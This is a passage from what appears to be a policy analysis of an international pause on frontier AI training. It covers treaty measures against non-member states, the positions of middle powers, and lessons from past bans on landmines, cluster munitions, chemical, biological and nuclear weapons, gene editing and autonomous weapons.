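| It can no longer learn from them | 47 months | 240 months |

Cutting off chips would delay this developer by more than two years. Cutting off knowledge as well would delay it much longer, but that is hardly possible, because the leaders have already published many methods and the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. A developer that started from an open-weight model might be much closer to the frontier than its own work alone would put it.

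An outsider that caught up with the leaders' frozen systems would not immediately have superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer that would take. But any further progress would put the outsider ahead, so the leaders would have to stop it, persuade it to join, or end their own pause.

### Who could carry on without the leaders

Few experts on AI policy in smaller countries expect any of those countries to reach the frontier. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht considers it exceedingly unlikely that middle powers (influential states other than the superpowers) will build frontier AI, and urges them to secure imports instead. Forethought, a research organisation, also thinks middle powers would find it very hard to catch up with the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that Europe, Japan and others could fall irretrievably behind even in the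 wider AI economy.

These judgements assume that the leaders keep advancing. If the frontier stood still for ten years, France's Mistral or a new state project might have better prospects. Either would still need chips, and the supply chain for them runs through only a few countries. It depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, American designers (mainly Nvidia), and memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

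MIRI concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies joined a pause, no outside country could realistically produce the most advanced AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete. This depends on China joining, because China is trying to reproduce the whole supply chain itself. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter more for what they sell than for the models they train, because any of them that stayed out could supply the other outsiders.

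The Gulf states can use their cheap energy to attract data centres. The Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi was under construction in November 2025, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates, which reduce the energy a data centre needs. Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly become the main limit on AI by 2030. A country with plenty of power might then attract companies from countries that had paused.

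A company that moved outside the agreement would still have to obtain chips or take its existing ones. Its researchers could move more easily than its chips. MIRI notes that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful of them could make a large difference to a project outside the agreement.

Other governments are investing in parts of the industry that a pause would barely affect. The Bennett School (2026) describes a British government unit, Sovereign AI, which invests in companies like a venture capital fund and has backed Isomorphic Labs, a developer of AI for drug design. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1 to 8 percent in ten years. Britain could keep its drug-design business under a treaty that allowed narrow applications, so it would lose less by joining than a country whose strategy depended on its own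 general model.

Several states may try to avoid choosing for as long as they can. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, and finds that such countries delay commitments, side with different powers on different questions and act as go-betweens. Delay would be harmless at the beginning of a pause if these countries were far from the frontier, but a South Korean delay in deciding about memory chips would be a more serious problem.

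### How the 2025 draft treats non-members

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is meant to put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage and make joining easy. MIRI recommends that members refuse to import AI services from non-members, so that outsiders can't undercut companies that obey the rules. Export controls would cover some raw materials as well as chips and chipmaking equipment. Members would also monitor how customers use their data centres, to stop outsiders from renting computing power for a forbidden training run.

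The rules would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad. A citizen of a member state could not lawfully fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere, and might face arrest for doing so in a non-member country. To discourage former AI developers from moving abroad, members would pay for them to take up safer research. Members would also offer asylum to people who exposed violations.

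Besides sharing computing power for permitted uses, richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. MIRI acknowledges that monitoring other countries could heavily burden a small economy with few intelligence services. It expects the United States and China to do most of this monitoring in the early years, when fewer members would have to watch more outsiders.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also lists sanctions and restrictions on assets. As founding members, the United States and China would be rich enough to impose very large losses on most countries with these measures. In the ten-country example, a penalty of 0.7 was enough. If both superpowers stopped trading with them, many states would lose far more than they could gain from AI training.

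An import ban on AI services may be harder to enforce than a ban on chips. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but anyone can use an online service through another country or run a copied model at home. Members could more easily stop a large company from paying a foreign AI supplier than stop its staff from using the supplier's services.

MIRI hopes a pause would have at least as much support as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has, but that might not be enough. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing that treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has lived with those four exceptions for decades, but if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a single comparable failure would defeat the purpose of a pause.

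A treaty might win wider support if it required less of countries that are far behind in AI. Iverson (2024) proposes a second tier for Nordhaus's climate club, whose members would have to charge only a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price to avoid tariffs. In Iverson's model, the United States and the European Union form a stable first tier. The world then cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination, but still only a third as much as would be ideal.

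An AI treaty could require the leading countries to stop frontier training under strict inspection, while other countries would only have to register their chips and accept a limit on training well below the frontier. These lighter duties would have to become stricter as those countries advanced, and they might then refuse. The treaty would also need to prevent companies in the leading countries from moving to countries with lighter duties.

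### What smaller states stand to gain and lose

Smaller states have a strong interest in restraining the United States and China. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as the leaders would, and they have almost no chance of winning the race themselves. To illustrate with Gan's payoffs, suppose a smaller state gets 1 if it survives while one superpower dominates and 2 if it survives and neither does. A race with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe that leaves one power in control is worth 0.6 to it. A pause with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe that prevents dominance is worth 1.8. The smaller state never gets the 3.2 that gives a leader a reason to advance alone.

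Such a state could support a pause by the leaders and still resent the terms. The draft treaty would let countries keep using today's most powerful models but not train new ones like them, and nearly all of those models are American or Chinese. Everyone else would depend on the United States and China for as long as the pause lasted, possibly for decades.

Scher and colleagues expect the Executive Council, which would begin with only the two superpowers, to add states with significant power or leverage over AI. This could give Taiwan's partners or the Netherlands a voice but would leave most countries outside, which could cause trouble. Barrett recalls that when Britain arranged a debate on climate change in the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry because they thought the subject belonged in the General Assembly, where each state has a vote.

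Cheap access to AI could make the terms easier to accept. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a middle power commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. Under a pause, both superpowers could offer something similar. If existing models were cheap to use and new ones weren't coming, a country would gain little by spending billions on a model of its own.

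The offer would have to be dependable. If the supplier could withdraw access during a quarrel, its customers would have a reason to keep their own developers in business. Smaller states already know from export controls that a superpower may restrict technology for its own purposes. A legal guarantee of supply would reduce the fear of being cut off, as would computing centres on the smaller states' own territory under joint inspection. However, those centres would also give their hosts more hardware to seize if the treaty collapsed.

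Smaller states can keep some influence without frontier models. Forethought suggests that they build factories, robots, batteries and chips, all of which become more valuable as AI improves. A state that did so would have something to trade with the superpowers and no need to free-ride on their pause.

### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Some supporters of a halt want middle powers to act before Washington and Beijing agree. In one design, a treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, the members would together increase their penalties in steps agreed in advance.

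By acting together, smaller states would spread any retaliation across their coalition. If the coalition grew large enough, each superpower might see an advantage in joining and helping to isolate the other. Smaller states, which would otherwise be likely to free-ride, could in principle start a pause in this way.

Trade penalties alone would probably not draw more countries into a coalition that starts with only 20 percent of them. In the ten-country example, suppose two countries form a coalition and outsiders can retaliate. A third country would avoid losses of 0.4 by joining, but would lose 0.7 by pausing and another 1.4 in tariff wars with the seven remaining outsiders. The United States and China would also each have far more to give up than an average country.

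The coalition would have more power if it controlled something the superpowers could not quickly replace. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea together could obstruct the production of advanced chips almost anywhere. But they depend heavily on American trade and protection. Washington could threaten or reward them one at a time, and each would know that the coalition weakened whenever another member gave in.

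Supporters suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. They also think a government would be hard to bribe if it believed an American or Chinese superintelligence would end its country's independence. This belief doesn't yet seem common among governments trying to secure access to American models.

The coalition would also have to act early. A superpower that expected superintelligence in twenty years might change course to avoid losing much of its trade, but if it expected to win the race within two to five years, it might accept enormous losses in the meantime.

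## What stigma has done to other weapons and technologies

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel landmines, without the United States, China or Russia. Campaigners argue that the treaty made mines so shameful that even countries that hadn't signed mostly stopped making, selling and using them. A norm against frontier training might likewise restrain the United States and China before either signed an agreement. That depends on how much of the non-signatories' restraint came from shame, and whether it lasted once they had a strong reason to abandon it.

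### Landmines and the countries that never joined

Governments first tried to restrict mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement whose members decide by consensus. The countries that used mines most would not agree to a ban (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the UN forum and return to Ottawa to sign it within fourteen months. Members of the resulting Ottawa Treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. So far 94 of them have finished destroying their stocks, which held more than 55 million mines.

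Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, also covers the 31 countries that were outside the treaty in 2025.

| | Signs of restraint among outsiders | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped; eight others don't seem to be making mines now | India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing them |
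| Transfer | No confirmed transfer between states from 1999 until late 2024 | The United States sent mines to Ukraine; Iran advertises them for export |
| Stockpiles | Down from about 160 million to under 50 million | Most of the fall is a revised estimate for China |
| Use | 27 of the 31 governments had no reported use in 2024–25 | Russia and Myanmar used mines extensively; Iran and North Korea laid them along their borders |

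The fall in mine stockpiles is much less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from a correction to the figure for China. Researchers once estimated that China had 110 million mines, but in 2014 China put the number below five million, and nobody outside China knows how it counted them.

Production is better evidence of stigma's effect, although a country with millions of mines in storage has little need to make more. Stigma may have influenced some manufacturers before it influenced their governments. Singapore has never promised to stop making mines, but its only known producer, a company with government links, said in 2015 that it had stopped making them.

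The near-disappearance of the landmine trade is the strongest evidence that stigma had an effect. Landmine Monitor credits the campaign and the stigma the treaty created. But the United States stopped exporting mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty, and mines are so cheap that exporters gave up little income. The record may also be incomplete. Iran said it had stopped exporting mines in 1997, yet deminers in Afghanistan later found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000.

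Countries that hadn't joined the landmine treaty were also reluctant to oppose it openly. The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the treaty, and no country voted against the resolution until Russia did in 2023, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024).

American policy on anti-personnel mines shows how far a treaty can influence a country that never signed it. Just Security reported that the United States had made none since 1997, long before President Obama made that practice official policy. Obama also limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. In 2020 the White House cancelled the limit, saying it could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage". President Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, contrary to his own policy. A Department of War memorandum (2025) removed the limit again.

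The same memorandum keeps the American commitment not to use mines that stay dangerous indefinitely. New mines must self-destruct within 30 days. The United States has therefore continued to accept a narrow norm against mines that kill farmers decades after a war, while its support for the wider norm against all anti-personnel mines has changed with the president.

### When a threat made mines attractive again

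Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will make mines. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, which the treaty doesn't allow. Researchers have found that both sides in the war use mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The treaty still has 162 members.

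The armed forces of three of the five countries had seen no need for mines. In 2022 the Finnish military described them as neither critical nor necessary. Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that "far more efficient and modern weapon systems" could do the job, and Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. When Finland's prime minister announced his country's withdrawal, he said it faced no immediate military threat. Governments therefore gave up the norm when mines might become useful, without waiting for proof that they were. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, so the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable.

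The five countries suffered little for leaving. At least 22 members expressed concern, as did the UN secretary-general, and more than 80,000 people signed a petition. But Landmine Monitor calls the public reaction of other members "relatively muted". Many of those members belong to NATO and depend on the same defences against Russia, so they had reason not to object strongly.

A pause on frontier training could fail in the same way. If the United States resumed training because it suspected China of cheating, American allies who shared the suspicion might barely condemn it. Stigma would then be a weaker deterrent just as the temptation to race grew.

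The treaty lasted more than 26 years before anyone left it, though Russia's neighbours felt fairly safe for most of those years. The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is much shorter, at five years.

### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many smaller explosives, some of which don't explode until a civilian disturbs them. Campaigners and sympathetic governments again worked outside the usual UN forum, and in 2008 they produced a treaty banning the weapons. It now has 112 members. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed case of a member using, making or transferring cluster munitions after joining, partly because countries that expected to need them stayed out. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

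For some years the stigma against cluster munitions seemed to affect countries that had not joined the ban too. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production in 2016, citing fewer orders and the political climate. According to The National (2026), Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had also stopped.

The war in Ukraine reversed much of this. Russia used cluster munitions repeatedly, including in civilian areas, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in summer 2023, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Biden called the decision difficult, but Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells. Handicap International (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States. DanChurchAid lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine,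 none of which belongs to the treaty, as confirmed users in 2025 and early 2026.

In a review paper for the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), the members say they have strengthened the global norm against these weapons, though they acknowledge that countries are joining more slowly and that non-members still use them. The members' own conduct supports their claim better than the conduct of non-members does. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants all members to condemn countries that still make or transfer the weapons. Condemnation is much easier than sanctions, yet campaigners evidently still have to press governments for it.

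### Biological weapons: a ban that a member broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids members to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union joined at the start, and China joined in 1984, so this norm had the support that the mine treaty lacked.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Moral revulsion played a part, but his advisers also thought the weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States also had little interest in a weapon that poorer countries might copy.

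In the early 1970s, about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid weapons research behind work on vaccines and medicines. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no firm proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

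Stigma gave Soviet leaders a reason to hide their biological weapons programme but not to end it. The lack of inspections also made the programme easier to justify. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, and nobody could show him otherwise.

The ban on biological weapons is a close precedent for secret cheating on an AI pause, because it covers development and production, and the forbidden work can look like permitted work. The Soviet programme ran for about 16 years before an insider exposed it. In Gan's main example, a country has at most 12 months to respond to a rival's secret AI project. Public disgust would not have revealed the Soviet laboratories, but inspectors would have more to look for under an AI pause, because frontier training needs far more electricity and specialised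 equipment than germ research does.

### Chemical weapons: violations that did not end the norm

Poison gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, though not its possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had gas but did not use it against one another on the battlefield.

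Shame only partly explains why the main European powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although Nazi Germany used poison gas to murder huge numbers of civilians in its death camps. Those powers could all retaliate with gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not. Gas was also awkward to use, since wind could blow it back on the attackers and trained soldiers had masks.

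The rule against using gas was unusually clear. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" leads to disputes about how much, where and against whom.

Iraq broke the norm against chemical weapons on a large scale in the 1980s, gassing Iranian troops and, in 1988, the Kurdish town of Halabja, where it killed thousands of people. Western governments that feared Iran and wanted Iraq to hold it off did little in response. Fear of an enemy was also behind the European withdrawals from the mine treaty.

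The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans possession as well as use and has its own inspectors. The United States, China and Russia are all members. Syria joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia pressed its ally to accept a deal, and Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not declared everything. International investigators blamed Syrian government forces for later attacks, including one with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The United States responded to some of these attacks with missile strikes in 2017 and 2018, while Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council.

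The Syrian government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid an attack, not out of shame. But the stigma attached to gas probably made the United States more willing to use force, since conventional weapons had already killed tens of thousands of Syrians without provoking a similar threat. Stigma could similarly help a pause by making other countries more willing to impose penalties. However, the United States could bomb Syria without much fear of retaliation, which would not be true of China.

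### Nuclear weapons: a taboo on use but not on possession

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that deterrence cannot fully explain this. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, although its opponents on the battlefield could not have retaliated with them. Tannenwald finds that American leaders worried about public opinion and allies, and that many came to regard the weapons as unacceptable in themselves. In the 1950s, Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the taboo as an obstacle and wanted to break it down.

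The same restraint has other explanations. Presidents feared that the Soviet Union or China would widen the war. They also lacked good targets and did not want to show other countries that nuclear weapons were useful. A government in that position might hold back even without a taboo.

Survey experiments suggest that the American public's aversion to using nuclear weapons depends partly on how effective they are compared with conventional ones. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely as a conventional strike to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when it was twice as likely.

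For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino later asked survey participants to imagine a war with Iran and choose between a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 Americans and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 percent preferred the nuclear attack.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and a taboo could restrain presidents and generals more than voters. But the answers are relevant to the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which 64 percent of Americans opposed superhuman AI at least until developers could prove it safe. Some of those people might change their minds if a president told them that racing would save American lives or keep China from winning.

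The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was meant to extend the stigma on using nuclear weapons to possessing them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for it, and it took effect in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and all are modernising their arsenals. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but most of that reduction came before the treaty, through American and Russian decisions and agreements.

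A nuclear power can respect the taboo against using nuclear weapons and still keep them for deterrence. To join the treaty, it would have to give up what it regards as its main protection. A norm against frontier training would require a similar sacrifice. A softer norm modeled on the taboo, which let countries build superintelligence but forbade its use, would be unlikely to work, because a system that escaped control could do harm before anyone decided to use it.

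### Gene editing: stigma aimed at scientists

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by altering a gene they could pass on to their own children. The organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that such births would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. (The Statement on Superintelligence sets very similar conditions for ending its prohibition.)

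More than a hundred Chinese scientists immediately condemned the experiment in a letter that called it crazy. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, removed a favourable report it had published. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited human embryos.

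A third edited child was born from He's experiment, but researchers have confirmed no such births elsewhere. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for implantation, but did not go ahead after Russian health officials called the idea premature.

The case of the gene-edited babies is the best evidence that stigma can work in China and can influence researchers themselves. Biologists depend on their colleagues for jobs, grants and publication, so disapproval can end a career. But the authorities had their own reasons to act, because the scientist had embarrassed the country and broken its medical guidelines. No ministry needed gene-edited babies, and few parents did, because they can usually avoid passing on an inherited disease by screening embryos. An AI researcher whose government considers the work vital to national power would have far more protection.

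The case also shows that insiders who disapprove may still keep quiet. Several American scientists knew of He's plans or the pregnancy before the announcement. Some advised him against it, but none made it public. If people who object to forbidden AI work behave the same way, an agreement cannot depend on them to come forward unprompted. The norm has not stopped preparation either, and American start-ups have been raising money for research on editing embryos since 2025.

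### Autonomous weapons: a norm that came late

In 2013, governments agreed to hold talks on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The talks continue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where efforts to ban mines had failed. On November 21, 2026, the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not promise to make it binding. Any one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision.

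The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but that those with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". His country was one of seven that had proposed immediate negotiations.

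Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the forum and write their own, as Axworthy did with mines. His process took 14 months, while the talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to agree to start drafting. The new treaty would probably begin without the main makers of military drones, just as the mine treaty began without the main military powers. But many armies were losing interest in mines at the time, while the drone makers' interest in autonomous weapons is growing.

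Opponents of autonomous weapons also lack a clear line between the weapons they oppose and other weapons. A missile that follows a target after a person has fired it is partly autonomous, and so is a drone that completes its attack after losing contact with its operator. Governments can condemn "killer robots" while disagreeing about which existing weapons fit the description.

### When stigma held, and how frontier training compares

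| What people condemned | What the norm mainly forbids | Military or practical value | Can others see a breach? | Position of the main powers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Use, production and possession | Low for most armies until 2022 | Use, yes | US, China and Russia outside | Wide restraint, now weakening |
| Cluster munitions | Use, production and possession | Moderate | Use, yes | US, China and Russia outside | Members comply; some outsiders use them |
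| Biological weapons | Development and possession | Disputed | Rarely | All joined | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Use, then also possession | Low against prepared armies | Use, usually | All joined | Mostly held, with serious breaches |
| Nuclear weapons | Use | High | Always | All have refrained since 1945 | No use since 1945 |
| Nuclear weapons (2017 treaty) | Possession | High | Usually | All nuclear powers outside | No effect on membership of the nuclear club |
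| Edited babies | Clinical use | Low | Only if someone reveals it | China punished the offender | No confirmed births outside one experiment |
| Autonomous weapons | Not yet settled | High and rising | Often unclear | US and Russia reluctant | No treaty |
| Frontier training | Development | Possibly very high | Large sites, yes; purpose, often not | US opposed; China ambiguous | No agreed norm |

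Whether countries give up a weapon or technology seems to depend most on how useful they think it is. Countries gave up landmines when their generals thought they could manage without them, and some took them up again when the threat grew. Frontier AI training would be harder to give up, because the American and Chinese governments both expect AI to bring military and economic power. Its value to them could still fall if they came to believe that nobody could control a more advanced system, since such a system would endanger the country that built it.

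Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because governments have not used them since 1945 despite their power. But a country that used one could expect retaliation, or at least a much wider war. Stigma may add to this deterrent without being strong enough to replace it. The equivalent deterrent for AI would be a rival that could restart its own training or sabotage the violator's project in time.

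Germ weapons are less visible than most of the others. People can photograph a minefield, a victim of sarin or a mushroom cloud, and the images create much of the outrage. The Soviet laboratories gave the public almost nothing to see, apart from an accident that officials explained away. A large data centre is easy to see, but a satellite picture does not show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Frontier training also has no identifiable victims yet, whereas mines had already maimed many people when campaigners set out to ban them.

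The rule against mines is clear because it depends on the design of a device, and the nuclear taboo is clear because it covers every nuclear explosion. A limit of 10²⁴ operations on AI training is equally exact, but ordinary people would struggle to see why exceeding it by one operation is shameful. "No superintelligence" is easier to understand, but a company can always deny that it has built it. A rule against training any new general-purpose model would come closest to the simplicity of "no gas", though it would also prohibit a lot of harmless work.

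Substitutes made several norms easier to keep. Armies could replace mines with other weapons and surveillance, and most parents could screen embryos instead of editing them. Under a pause, companies could keep selling existing models and build narrow systems for tasks such as drug design. These would satisfy many customers, but not a government that wanted a more powerful general system than its rival had.

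The mine treaty did not need the support of the main powers, because each country that gave up its mines saved lives whatever Russia did. Nor does such support guarantee that a ban will hold, since the Soviet Union signed the ban on germ weapons and then broke it. A norm against frontier training would need the support of the United States and China more than the mine treaty needed the main powers, and that support is nearly indispensable because almost nobody else does such training. Without it, the norm would probably achieve as little as the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has among the nuclear powers.
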